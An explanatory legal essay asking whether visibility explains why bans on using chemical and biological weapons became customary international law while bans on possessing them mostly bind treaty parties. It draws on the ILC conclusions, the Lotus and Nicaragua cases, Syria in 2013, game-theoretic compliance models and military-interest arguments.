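# Does visibility explain why bans on using weapons become customary law while bans on possessing them mostly bind treaty parties?

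## Customary law and the two kinds of weapons ban

International law restricts weapons mainly through two kinds of rule. A use ban forbids using a weapon, such as firing shells filled with nerve agent. A possession ban forbids developing, making or holding it. A state can accept one without the other. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1925 ban on gas warfare but still held a very large chemical arsenal in 1990. Governments could restrict other technologies in the same two ways. With artificial intelligence, they could forbid building a system or forbid certain uses of it.

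Bans on using chemical and biological weapons are part of customary international law ("custom" for short), which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Bans on possessing the same weapons bind mainly the states that joined a treaty. This asymmetry needs explaining, and it depends on how treaties and custom each come to bind a state.

### How a treaty binds

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds by consent. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. A state can consent by signature, ratification (a formal confirmation that usually follows signature), accession (joining a treaty that others have already concluded) or any other means the parties agree on. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith. A state that is not a party has no duty under the treaty unless the parties intend to create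 one for it and it accepts that duty expressly and in writing.

Parties can also leave. Many arms treaties contain an exit clause that sets the terms for withdrawal. If a treaty has no such clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more generous. It lets a party withdraw on 90 days' notice if the party decides for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Crawford (2018), a judge of the International Court of Justice, describes these terms in *International Law and the Problem of Change*, which compares the chemical and nuclear bans.

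### How custom binds

A state does not have to sign a treaty to be bound by customary law. The standard modern guide to identifying that law is *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a set of sixteen conclusions with commentaries by the International Law Commission, the expert body that codifies international law for the United Nations. That December, the UN General Assembly took note of the conclusions in a resolution of the same name and commended them to the attention of states. The conclusions define custom as "a general practice that is accepted as law", and anyone who claims that a customary rule exists has to show the general practice and its acceptance as law separately.

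The first half is state practice, which includes what states do, what they say and, in some circumstances, what they refrain from doing. Diplomatic letters, votes on resolutions, national laws, court decisions and the conduct of troops in the field can all count. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. The second half is *opinio juris*, the acceptance that the law requires, permits or forbids the practice. A practice that states follow only out of habit, courtesy or convenience does not make law.

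A 1960 case shows that practice can exist without *opinio juris*. Portugal claimed a right to move troops and armed police across Indian territory between its coastal possession of Daman and its inland enclaves. Such crossings had happened many times, but Portugal had needed permission each time. The International Court of Justice held that needing permission was the opposite of having a right, so the practice lacked *opinio juris* and created no customary right. The Commission likewise calls a belief about the law with no practice behind it "mere aspiration".

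This method is awkward to apply to bans, because a state obeys a ban by doing nothing. The Commission concedes that affirmative practice can be hard to find for prohibitive rules, and that such cases tend to depend on whether states accept the inaction as law. The inaction must also be deliberate to count as practice.

A treaty can record an existing customary rule, help establish an emerging one, or start a practice that later becomes custom. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* expressly allows for a treaty rule to bind non-parties as custom. It also provides that a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duties it has independently of that treaty. A state that withdrew from the Chemical Weapons Convention would therefore be free of the treaty's ban on stockpiling after 90 days, but custom would still forbid it to use chemical weapons.

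A state can be exempt from a general customary rule only as a persistent objector, which means that it openly opposed the rule while the rule was forming and has kept up its opposition since. The Commission requires that the objection be clear, that other governments know of it, and that the state repeat it whenever silence would suggest that it had given up. An objection made after the rule has formed does not exempt the state, and a state that drops its objection becomes bound. If a significant number of states object, there may be no general practice accepted as law, and therefore no customary rule.

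### What the three main instruments forbid

Three treaties contain most of the written law on chemical and biological weapons.

| Instrument | Use | Development, production and stockpiling |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Forbidden in war | Not covered |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Absent from the list of banned acts; covered by a later agreed reading | Forbidden |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Forbidden in all circumstances | Forbidden, with a duty to destroy existing stocks |

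The oldest of them, in full the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), also covers "bacteriological methods of warfare". According to the preamble, its drafters wanted the prohibition to be "universally accepted as a part of International Law", which is close to asking for a customary rule. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a centenary history, counts 146 parties as of April 2025 and notes that the Protocol, as part of the laws of war, put no limit on acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. Thirty-seven states narrowed even the ban on use by joining with a reservation that kept a right to retaliate if an enemy broke the Protocol first, which made it closer to a no-first-use promise for them.

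Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. The drafters left the ban on use to the Geneva Protocol, but at a review conference in 1996 the parties agreed that using such weapons would effectively violate the Convention too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans both the use and the possession of chemical weapons. It also requires parties to declare any they own, destroy them on a timetable and admit inspectors from a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A party can request a "challenge inspection" of another that it suspects of cheating. Crawford counts 193 parties as of 2018. Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

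### Where custom stands

The usual reference for customary law in this area is a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which took almost ten years and lists 161 rules. Rule 73 prohibits the use of biological weapons, and Rule 74 prohibits the use of chemical weapons. According to the ICRC's factsheet *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* (2021), Rule 74 applies in both wars between states and civil wars, and to states outside the Convention as well as armed groups.

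The argument for Rule 73, which bans the use of biological weapons, draws on a ban on possessing them. In *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)*, a chapter of the 2005 study, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck start with the 37 reservations to the Geneva Protocol, 17 of which had been withdrawn. Of the 20 states that kept theirs, all but Angola and Israel had joined the Biological Weapons Convention and so could not lawfully hold the weapons they would need for retaliation. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck then point to three decades of effort to eliminate biological weapons and infer that states think the weapons should not exist, and therefore that nobody may use them in any circumstances.

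*Twenty years on* (Maritano, 2025), a retrospective from the ICRC's own legal staff, reports that the study drew on researchers in nearly fifty countries and archive work on nearly forty armed conflicts. It also acknowledges that the method still attracts criticism. Critics dispute, for example, whether practice means only what states do or also what they say. The United States government objected early on that the study relied too heavily on written material such as military manuals and too little on what armies do in operations. In *Assessing the authority of the ICRC customary IHL study*, Milanovic and Sivakumaran (2022) traced how governments and courts have cited the study. They found that its authority keeps rising, to the point where some decision-makers accept a rule as custom simply because the study lists it. A long string of citations to Rule 74 is therefore weaker evidence than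 it looks, because many of them may go back to one source. This matters little for the ban on using chemical weapons, which has ample support elsewhere.

### The asymmetry and its limits

The study has no rule against possessing chemical or biological weapons to match Rules 73 and 74. That omission alone is limited evidence that the ban on possession isn't customary, because the ICRC's mandate was to find the customary rules that apply in armed conflict, and peacetime stockpiles largely fall outside that subject. The better evidence is that governments and lawyers routinely describe the ban on use as custom but usually cite the two conventions for the ban on possession.

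This tendency has exceptions on both sides. Crawford saw "growing support" for a customary ban on possessing chemical weapons, which he treated as almost a corollary of a ban on using them in reprisal. Some evidence supports him, since no state now defends possessing chemical weapons, even for deterrence, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea have all officially denied making or holding them. But these denials are ambiguous, because a government may deny having a stockpile either because it thinks the law forbids one or because admitting to it would be embarrassing or dangerous.

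Some bans on use have not become custom. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that customary law contained no comprehensive ban on using nuclear weapons. It saw an *opinio juris* against their use beginning to form, but held back by several states' continuing attachment to nuclear deterrence. So a ban does not become custom just because it covers use, and any explanation of the asymmetry must also account for the nuclear case.

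For chemical weapons, the gap between a customary ban and a treaty ban is small in practice, because the treaty ban on possession has 193 parties and so covers nearly every government. A customary ban also binds the few states outside the treaty and any that leave it.

### Syria in 2013

Syria was one of those few. It had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets carrying sarin hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013, in an attack the Syrian government denied making. In a post on the blog Opinio Juris, *Obama's Bizarre New Theory of Customary International Law*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued that because the Convention did not directly bind Syria, a legal complaint based on the Convention's ban on use had to assume that custom contained the same ban. Heller had no doubt that it did, given that 96 per cent of the world's states had ratified the Convention.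 The British government took the same view of custom in a legal position published that August. Crawford cites that position together with the UN investigators' report on Ghouta.

The Geneva Protocol, which Syria ratified in 1968, offered a second route, but readers of the post disputed whether it applies to civil wars. Heller thought it does not, citing a 1969 General Assembly resolution that refers to international armed conflicts. Others pointed out that Britain had condemned Iraq's gassing of its own civilians at Halabja in 1988. Another reader raised the harder problem that when a party to the Convention refrains from using gas, the treaty already explains its restraint. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of custom, and the practice of states outside the treaty is more telling. On that view, the 96 per cent figure is weaker proof than Heller took it to be, and the case for custom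 depends more on the older history of the ban and on how governments react when someone breaks it.

Other governments could call Syria's use of sarin illegal on the day it happened, but to make its possession of chemical weapons illegal they needed Syria's consent or an order from the UN Security Council. Before the autumn of 2013, no treaty forbade Syria to own such weapons, and a customary ban on owning them was at best emerging. That autumn, Syria joined the Convention under threat of American air strikes, and the Council ordered the elimination of its arsenal. These steps gave Syria a clear duty to declare and destroy the weapons.

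This division has three main possible explanations. The visibility explanation is that other states can see the use of a weapon, trace it to someone and condemn it, whereas giving up a weapon attracts little notice and is hard to check, so only use leaves the public record from which custom develops. The explanation from military interest is that states accept universal bans on acts they can do without, but keep the weapons as a deterrent or as insurance against states that cheat. The explanation from the structure of the law is that the laws of war have long governed conduct in battle through custom, while disarmament needs definitions, deadlines and inspectors that only a negotiated treaty can supply.

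## The case that visibility explains the difference

The visibility explanation has no single author. It combines legal premises from the International Law Commission, which wrote them for custom in general and not for weapons, with premises about behaviour from scholars who use game theory to ask why states obey unwritten rules. It makes two claims, either of which could be right without the other. The claim about evidence is that only the use of weapons normally leaves a public record. The claim about incentives is that a state has more reason to obey a rule if others would find out about a breach.

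### When conduct and silence count

The claim about evidence rests on the Commission's commentaries in the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission finds it hard to see how confidential conduct could help to make custom before any other state has learned of it, a difficulty that also affects custom on espionage and covert force. The public need not know, so what governments tell one another in private can count, and presumably so can what their spies find out.

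Under this requirement, a government's private decision not to make nerve agent doesn't help establish a customary ban, and secret production doesn't count as practice against one. A customary ban on possession is therefore hindered more by a lack of evidence for it than by evidence against it.

Only deliberate inaction counts as state practice, so the Commission warns against assuming that a state's inaction is deliberate. Its examples of inaction that can count include not prosecuting a foreign official and not using force, and in both cases a government typically faces a decision at a particular moment. Many states without chemical weapons have probably never faced such a decision, because they lack the industry, the money or an enemy that would justify the effort. The Commission also wants the states whose practice counts to include those that had an opportunity to apply the rule. For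 a possession ban, those are the states that could have built the weapon and did not, and outsiders would need to know both that a state was able to build it and that it didn't.

Evidence that states accept abstention as law comes partly from the states that abstain and partly from those in a position to react when another state does not. The silence of states in that position can count as acceptance of the conduct, but only if it meets three conditions. They must have known of the conduct, or it must have been so widely publicised that they can be presumed to have known. They must have had the time and ability to respond. The conduct must also have called for a response, as it may when it harms their interests. A gas attack on a neighbour's army will normally meet all three conditions. A hidden stockpile does not meet the first, so other governments' silence is not evidence that they think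 the stockpile lawful.

Courts can recognise a customary right with little documentary evidence if the conduct was open. In 2009 the International Court of Justice considered whether Costa Ricans living on the bank of the San Juan River had a customary right to fish there for food. The area was remote and sparsely populated, so the Court did not expect to find official documents about the fishing. But the fishing had gone on unquestioned for a very long time, and, as the Commission notes, the Court gave weight to Nicaragua's failure to deny the right. A court can't draw the same inference from silence about secret stockpiles, because governments can't question a practice they don't know about.

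### The *Lotus* case

The classic ruling on abstention arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when the French steamship *Lotus* hit the Turkish steamship *Boz-Kourt*. The Turkish ship sank and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the officer of the watch on the *Lotus*, and France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies could bring such a case. That October the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

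France relied partly on the rarity of such prosecutions. In 1927 the Court replied that rarity showed, at most, that states had often abstained from prosecuting. It did not show that they felt obliged to abstain, and only abstention from a sense of duty could make custom. The Court also noted that when Italian and Belgian courts had taken up earlier collision cases, the French and German governments concerned had not protested. It thought they would hardly have kept quiet if they had really believed the prosecutions broke international law.

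Turkey won. Serdy (2026), in a post for the centenary of the collision, reports that nearly everyone now disapproves of the judgment. The Commission still draws on the judgment's passages about abstention and protest.

The same reasoning supports treating a ban on using weapons as customary law more than it supports treating a ban on possessing them that way. A long list of states that have never owned nerve agent has the same weakness as France's argument, because those states may have gone without it because of duty, indifference or poverty. Governments' reactions to a departure from the pattern are better evidence of what they think the law is, but governments can react only to departures they see.

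### From event to record

A chemical attack tends to produce such reactions in a fairly regular order, and most of the steps are missing for a secret stockpile.

| Step | Chemical attack | Secret stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Happens at a known time and place, often with casualties | Continues for years without a moment that draws attention |
| Attribution | Investigators ask who fired the weapon, and the answer may be disputed | Usually easy, but only after someone finds the stockpile |
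| Protest | Victims and other governments can condemn the attack as unlawful | None until discovery |
| Answer | The accused government denies the attack, excuses it or claims a right to it | None until someone makes an accusation |
| Record | Dated statements by several governments, some of them about the law | Usually nothing |

The accused government's answer can be especially useful evidence of a customary rule. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), which arose from United States support for armed rebels. The Court held that a customary rule does not need perfect obedience, as long as states generally comply and treat departures as breaches rather than signs of a new rule. If a state appears to break a recognised rule but defends itself by pleading an exception within it, the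 plea confirms the rule, even if the exception does not cover what the state did. The Commission adds that breaches are less of an obstacle to finding a general practice when the state denies the violation or expresses support for the rule.

A flat denial is weaker evidence than an excuse that a government accepts a ban as law, though. Pleading an exception concedes that one is needed, while a government that denies using the weapon disputes only the facts and may be more worried about sanctions or air strikes than about the law. The *Nicaragua* passage also concerns a rule that states already recognise, so it explains how a ban can survive breaches better than it explains how the ban arose.

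Protests also vary in how clearly they show a state's legal view. The Commission regards an express public statement that custom forbids a practice as the clearest sign of that view, so a government that calls an attack illegal provides stronger evidence than one that calls it barbaric.

This account implies, oddly, that a ban may have better evidence behind it if someone occasionally breaks it and is widely condemned than if everyone silently obeys it. This can be true only up to a point, because practice still has to be close to uniform.

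Governments can also create a record about possession, because the Commission counts both words and actions as practice. A state can pass a law against making a weapon, announce that it has none or destroy its stocks in front of foreign observers. Destroying an expensive arsenal would be strong evidence, since the Commission thinks that conduct is more likely to reflect a belief about the law when it requires a state to give up a good deal. A possession ban could therefore gather the evidence that custom needs. Statements require less of a state, however, and a false announcement looks the same as a true one unless someone can check it. A state that never had the weapon also can't provide the stronger evidence of destroying it.

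### Not using a weapon is silent too

One objection to this argument is that states do nothing both when they refrain from using gas and when they refrain from owning it. If inaction is poor evidence for a ban on possession, it should be equally poor evidence for a ban on use.

The reply is that a lack of reported breaches is evidence of compliance when a breach would probably have been noticed. Suppose that 80 of 100 states comply with each ban and 20 break it. Suppose also that outsiders notice 90 per cent of uses but only 10 per cent of secret stockpiles, and never accuse a state falsely.

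| | Ban on use | Ban on possession |
|---|---|---|
| States that comply | 80 | 80 |
| States that break the ban and get noticed | 18 | 2 |
| States that break the ban unnoticed | 2 | 18 |
| States about which outsiders notice nothing | 82 | 98 |
| Chance that one of these states complies | 80/82, or 98 per cent | 80/98, or 82 per cent |

An observer who knew only the overall rate would give any state an 80 per cent chance of complying. Hearing nothing about a state using the weapon raises that chance to 98 per cent, but hearing nothing about a stockpile raises it only to 82 per cent. If a share *c* of states comply and outsiders notice a share *d* of breaches, the chance that a state with no known breach complies is *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)). When *d* is close to zero, this is close to *c*, so the observer has learned almost nothing.

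These numbers are invented, and 90 per cent may be too high. The Commission cites a 1995 decision in which the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia noted how hard it is to observe states' conduct on the battlefield. If outsiders noticed only half of all uses, ten violators would escape notice, and a state not seen using the weapon would have an 80 in 90 chance of complying, or 89 per cent. Silence about use would still be stronger evidence of compliance than silence about stockpiles, but the gap would be less than half as large.

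If inspectors found 90 per cent of secret stockpiles, the absence of reports of possession would be as informative as the absence of reports of use. But inspectors normally get that kind of access under a treaty, and the treaty is then enough to explain the restraint without a customary rule.

The example also counts different kinds of compliance together. Some of the 80 states that never used gas had the weapon, a war and a reason to use it, while others had none of these. Restraint by the first group is much better evidence of a rule, and outsiders can often recognise it because they know who was at war. To identify similar restraint about possession, they would have to know which governments seriously considered a weapons programme and rejected it, and governments rarely publish that.

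### Compliance and motive

Even perfect detection would establish only that states comply. Proof that 80 states held no chemical weapons would not show whether they thought the law required this. France lost on this point in the *Lotus* case because it could not show why states had abstained.

Goldsmith and Posner (1999), in *A Theory of Customary International Law*, argue that states do not comply with custom from a sense of moral or legal obligation. In their view, what lawyers call custom is mostly states pursuing their own interests, sometimes under pressure from stronger states. If they are right, the fact that a state abstains from a weapon is almost no evidence that the law forbids it.

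Protests and excuses are useful evidence here because governments give reasons when they make them. A state puts its legal view on record when it condemns an attack as illegal or when, accused of one itself, it pleads an exception. Either statement may be insincere, but lawyers can still learn from it what governments feel able to say in public. A government that has called gas attacks illegal will also find it awkward to defend one of its own.

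So the contrast between use and possession is probably sharper for motive than for compliance. Better sensors or spies could reveal more about who holds which weapons, but this would produce public legal argument only if governments acted on what they learned. A government that discovers a rival's stockpile may keep quiet to protect its source.

### How states learn from one another

The claim about incentives starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two states are better off if both keep a rule than if both break it, but each gains by breaking it whatever the other does. Norman and Trachtman (2005), in *The Customary International Law Game*, illustrate this with payoffs of 3 each if both states comply and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In a single round, both defect. If they interact repeatedly with no known last round, the fear of losing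 future cooperation can keep both complying.

Whether it does so depends on several conditions, including how many states take part, how often they meet, how patient they are and what they know about one another's compliance. Norman and Trachtman point out that a state may be unable to punish a violation, such as pollution at sea or a terrorist attack, because it does not know who committed it. But their formal model assumes perfect information, so it does not measure how much secrecy matters.

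A small extension of their example illustrates how the chance of detection affects compliance. Suppose that a breach, once noticed, ends cooperation for good, which is one of the responses they consider. Breaking the rule gains a state 1 now, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If someone notices, the state loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Let *p* be the chance that someone notices, and let *δ* be the value the state puts on a payoff next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. The expected future loss is then *pδ*/(1 − *δ*), and the state complies if this is at least 1, which is equivalent to *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

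If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, a state will comply as long as it values the next round at least about 53 per cent as much as the present one. If the chance is 10 per cent, that minimum rises to about 91 per cent. Most governments might meet the first standard, but a government facing a war or an election next year could easily fall short of the second.

Verdier and Voeten (2014) argue in *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law* that a state obeys custom because breaking a rule would set a precedent that could undermine a rule it wants to keep, rather than because of the threat of retaliation. Custom seems easier to damage in this way than a treaty. Meyer (2015), in *How Different Are Treaties and Modern Customary International Law?*, a reply to their article, quotes the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato's view that customary law can change only when departures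 from old rules acquire legal effect. Protest therefore serves to keep a breach from becoming an example that others may follow.

Verdier and Voeten's main evidence comes from state immunity, the customary rule that shields governments from lawsuits in foreign courts. In 1903 a Belgian court let a company sue the Netherlands. The Dutch could have responded by letting people sue Belgium in Dutch courts, but they kept granting full immunity to every state for several more decades, and changed course only after most of their export partners had. In *A Response to Professors Meyer, Ohlin and Lorite Escorihuela* (2015), Verdier and Voeten suggest that the Dutch feared an exception for Belgium would look like abandoning the rule. A companion article, *How Does Customary International Law Change?*, tests the theory with data on 121 states.

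Verdier and Voeten say in a footnote that the effect of precedent will be much weaker where practice is not public or where states can easily disguise violations. They add that reciprocity, retaliation and reputation cannot have much effect either if other states do not know about the breach. This is the closest any of these scholars comes to stating the visibility explanation, although the passage is about custom in general and does not mention weapons.

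The visibility explanation is an inference from Verdier and Voeten's theory, which they did not test. Court rulings on immunity are public, so data on immunity cannot show what happens to a customary rule when states can break it in secret. Verdier and Voeten also concede that they cannot show whether precedent matters more or less than retaliation or reputation. This does little harm to the visibility explanation, because secrecy weakens all three.

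The theory implies that a government that values the ban on gas has two reasons not to use gas openly. Open use would invite punishment, and it would make it easier for someone else to justify the next attack. A secret stockpile creates neither risk until someone finds it. In the meantime, the owner can keep benefiting from everyone else's restraint without weakening the rule.

The theory also leaves room for explanations unrelated to visibility. In *Precedent and Custom* (2015), another reply to the 2014 article, Ohlin asked what happens when a state's survival is at stake. Verdier and Voeten accept that their theory predicts non-compliance in such situations, and that custom is less likely to emerge where they are common. A government may keep a weapon for such an emergency, which would give it a reason to resist a possession ban even if everyone could see what it held.

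### Three properties behind the word "visible"

The word "visible" runs together three properties, and a weapon or an act can have one without the others.

An attack happens on a particular date, so governments have an occasion to respond, and lawyers can ask whether they did so within a reasonable time. Possession can last for decades. Even when everybody knows about it, there may be no particular day on which a government has to protest or seem to acquiesce.

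Another property is being attributable. Everyone may see a terrorist attack without knowing who carried it out. Governments can still condemn it, and the condemnation is evidence of what they think the law is, but nobody has to answer for the attack and there is nobody to punish. Possession is at least as easy to attribute as use. A warehouse full of gas shells on a state's own military base leaves little doubt about who owns them, whereas Syria could deny firing the rockets that hit Ghouta.

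The last property, which the worked example measures, is how easily others can confirm that a weapon is absent. This varies a good deal between weapons. Other states can tell without an inspection that a country has no aircraft carrier, but a modest stock of nerve agent can sit in an ordinary building, and a civilian chemical industry can hide its production. The visibility of use varies too, since a single shell in a remote valley is easier to miss than an attack on a city.

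Chemical weapons fit the visibility explanation well because their use and possession differ in two relevant ways. An attack is an event, and it is fairly easy to check that none has happened, whereas keeping a small hidden stock is an ongoing state that is hard to rule out. The explanation's prediction is less definite for large, conspicuous weapons, where use and possession differ only in that use is an event. If ease of checking matters more, a ban on owning these weapons should become customary law about as readily as a ban on using them. If being an event matters more, the ban on owning them should still become customary law less readily.

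Nuclear arsenals suggest that both versions of the visibility explanation have limits. Several governments openly declare theirs, yet no customary ban on possession has followed. A declared arsenal is known state practice that counts against a ban, whereas a secret stockpile adds nothing to the legal record.

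## The case that military interest explains the difference

Custom lets states own nuclear weapons that they openly declare, so secrecy cannot be the reason it permits them. A simpler explanation is that these states want to keep their weapons. On this view, states accept a ban on using a weapon when each would rather fight a war in which nobody uses it than one in which everybody does. They refuse a ban on owning it because a stock deters attack and lets them retaliate if an enemy breaks the ban on use.

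A stock of gas also helps to enforce the ban on use, because an army that expects gas in reply gains little by using it first. A state that destroyed its stock could no longer answer in kind and would have to trust its enemy or rely on other weapons. A government can therefore sincerely support a ban on use and still oppose a ban on possession.

### Interest and restraint

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, studied past attempts to restrict weapons to judge the prospects for limits on military AI. They argue that the success of arms control depends on its desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's perceived military value and its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of upsetting the political order. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep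 to it and verify that others do, and on how many states have to take part.

Scharre and Lamberth think the desirability of arms control depends most on a weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but they give their owners a decisive advantage, which they think has prevented nuclear disarmament. Gas also has some military value because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. Most states have decided that this advantage is not worth the extra suffering and the risk of gas being used against them in return.

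Fear of retaliation appears to matter a great deal. Lamberth and Scharre's journal article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. This finding is also compatible with the visibility explanation, because a state can only retaliate for a violation it knows about.

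The framework has two limits as an explanation of custom. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if states hold back, and they find that its legal status makes little difference to whether they do. Their cases are therefore better evidence about when states show restraint than about when restraint becomes law. The reasoning can also become circular if a weapon is judged useless because states gave it up. Avoiding this requires evidence of the weapon's value from before the ban, such as war plans or budgets.

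Goldsmith and Posner explain custom by self-interest, and they sort the behaviour that lawyers call custom into four patterns. In the first, states' interests coincide, as when warships leave enemy fishing boats alone because they have more important tasks. In the second, a strong state coerces weaker ones. In the third, two states hold back because each fears the other's retaliation. In the fourth, states need a common practice but care little which one they choose.

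The ban on using gas fits two of these patterns. It is a coincidence of interest when a state with little use for gas obeys it, and cooperation when two well-armed enemies obey it for fear of retaliation. A ban on possession also suits a state that never wanted the weapon, but it would take away the armed enemies' means of retaliation, which keeps them cooperating. The theory therefore predicts that a possession ban will have wide support among states without the weapon and that owners will resist it. It explains less well why governments call a gas attack illegal and not merely unwise.

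### The negotiations of the 1920s

The negotiators of the Geneva Protocol started with a United States proposal in 1925 to ban exports of poison gas, rather than its use. Zanders describes how delegates objected that an export ban would put countries without a chemical industry at a great disadvantage, since the producers would keep their own supply. According to a history that Crawford cites, the Brazilian delegate considered gas an effective defence for weak countries. A ban on use placed the same restriction on every country, whether or not it produced gas.

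The victors of the First World War had already written bans on possession into the peace treaties, which forbade Germany and Hungary to make, hold or import chemical weapons. The victors could evidently draft such a rule, and they imposed it where other states would bear the burden. This fits the explanation from military interest well.

Other parts of the record fit the military-interest explanation less well. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee on gas reported that nobody could restrict or supervise research into new gases, and that growing peacetime uses made it impossible to limit manufacture. These objections concern verification and civilian industry. The subcommittee also wanted to ban the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants, leaving armies free to use it against enemy troops. The American delegation rejected that advice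 and proposed a complete ban on use, which the other four powers accepted. Public opinion had pushed the subject onto the agenda. If military interest alone had decided the matter, the ban on use would probably have been much narrower.

### The right to reply in kind

The reservations to the Geneva Protocol are the clearest evidence that states wanted to keep gas for retaliation. France, Britain and the Soviet Union all made them. *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines their wording. Under a typical reservation, the Protocol bound the state only towards other parties, and ceased to bind it towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the Protocol.

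The reservations went further than the ordinary right of reprisal. A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that a state commits in response to an enemy's illegal act, to make the enemy obey the rules again. It must be proportionate to the original breach, and the rule stays in force throughout. A reservation, read literally, suspended the Protocol between the two enemies for the rest of the war. It also allowed a state to respond to an attack on an ally, or to hold every member of an enemy alliance responsible for what one had done. SIPRI doubted that a state could lawfully go that far, because a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's purpose.

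SIPRI also argued that custom had made most of this obsolete by the early 1970s. Even if an enemy's gas attack released a state from the Protocol, the customary ban on use still applied, so any retaliation had to qualify as a reprisal. A government could no longer preserve its freedom of action by attaching conditions to the treaty.

The United States' position in 1970 suggests that states kept the right to retaliate with a weapon only if they kept a stock of it. President Nixon's administration had renounced biological weapons altogether but had given up only the first use of chemical ones. When it asked the Senate to approve the Protocol, it proposed a reservation allowing retaliation with gas but not with bacteriological weapons. The Netherlands had made the same distinction in 1930.

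Most reserving states have since withdrawn their reservations, which Zanders attributes to a wish to avoid contradicting the two later conventions. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a reference page that the Nuclear Threat Initiative stopped updating in April 2026, lists 23 states that still have them, including China, India, Israel and the United States. All but Israel and North Korea have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they cannot lawfully retaliate with gas even with their reservations. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), which called on the remaining states to withdraw their reservations, by 181 votes to none with two abstentions. Israel and the United States had abstained on the text in committee, according to the United Nations.

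The order of events is what one would expect if states kept the right to retaliate for as long as they wanted the weapon. But it is weak evidence of their motive, because a state that has promised to destroy its stock has good reason to make its older commitments consistent with that promise anyway.

The right to retaliate also explains why Crawford treats a customary ban on possession "almost as a corollary" of one on chemical reprisals. The likely reasoning is that a state that may not use gas first or in reply has no lawful use for a stockpile. If governments kept gas to retaliate, a ban on reprisals removes the only justification they could give in public.

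The word "almost" is needed because a stock of weapons can deter even if using it would be illegal. An enemy cannot be sure that a government facing defeat would obey the law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck argued in the opposite direction, from the ban on holding biological weapons to a ban on using them in retaliation. Either inference may be sound, but anyone who relied on both for the same weapon would be arguing in a circle.

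### Nuclear weapons before the Court

The best evidence that military interest explains the difference is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, in which the Court found no comprehensive customary ban on using these weapons. No state had used one in war since 1945, and some governments argued that this restraint expressed a legal duty. States that relied on deterrence replied that they had always reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence, and that the weapons had gone unused only because no situation had justified using them.

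Crawford recounts that the Court found governments "profoundly divided" over what the restraint meant, and would not infer *opinio juris* from it. The General Assembly had been passing resolutions against nuclear weapons since 1961, but the states that owned the weapons had refused to support those resolutions. The Court found that there was no general rule, rather than exempting the nuclear powers as persistent objectors from a rule that bound everyone else.

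The Court also considered nuclear powers' promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. Some of these promises made an exception for aggression supported by another nuclear power. Britain made a similar exception in 2001, after the opinion, when it ratified a protocol to the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-free zone. These exceptions resemble the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, but they allow a nuclear response even to an attack with conventional weapons.

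Visibility cannot explain this result. Nobody could have missed a nuclear attack on a city, so the record of non-use was about as reliable as evidence of abstention can be. But states did not agree that the law required them to abstain, and those that valued the weapon had good reason to withhold their agreement. They did so by stating their legal position in public, which is the kind of evidence the visibility explanation also relies on. The opinion is therefore compatible with the claim that visible conduct helps custom form, but it refutes any claim that visible restraint is enough to create it.

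### How far interest depends on checking

Defenders of the visibility explanation can reply that military interest is not a separate cause. A government may want a stock of a weapon only because it cannot tell whether its rivals have one. If it could verify that they had none, it might give up its own.

Whether this is right depends on what the stock is for. Suppose a government must choose between disarming and keeping a stock without knowing whether its rival has disarmed. The table gives invented values for each outcome.

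| The government's choice | Rival has disarmed | Rival has a secret stock |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 3 | 0 |
| Keep a stock that is useful only against the rival's stock | 2.5 | 2 |
| Keep a stock that also deters ordinary attack | 3.5 | 3 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival has disarmed. Disarming is then worth 3*q* on average, and keeping a stock purely as insurance is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 0.8, so a government that is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival has disarmed should disarm too. Inspectors could provide that confidence. But if the stock also deters an ordinary invasion, keeping it is better whether or not the rival has disarmed, and inspections would not change the decision.

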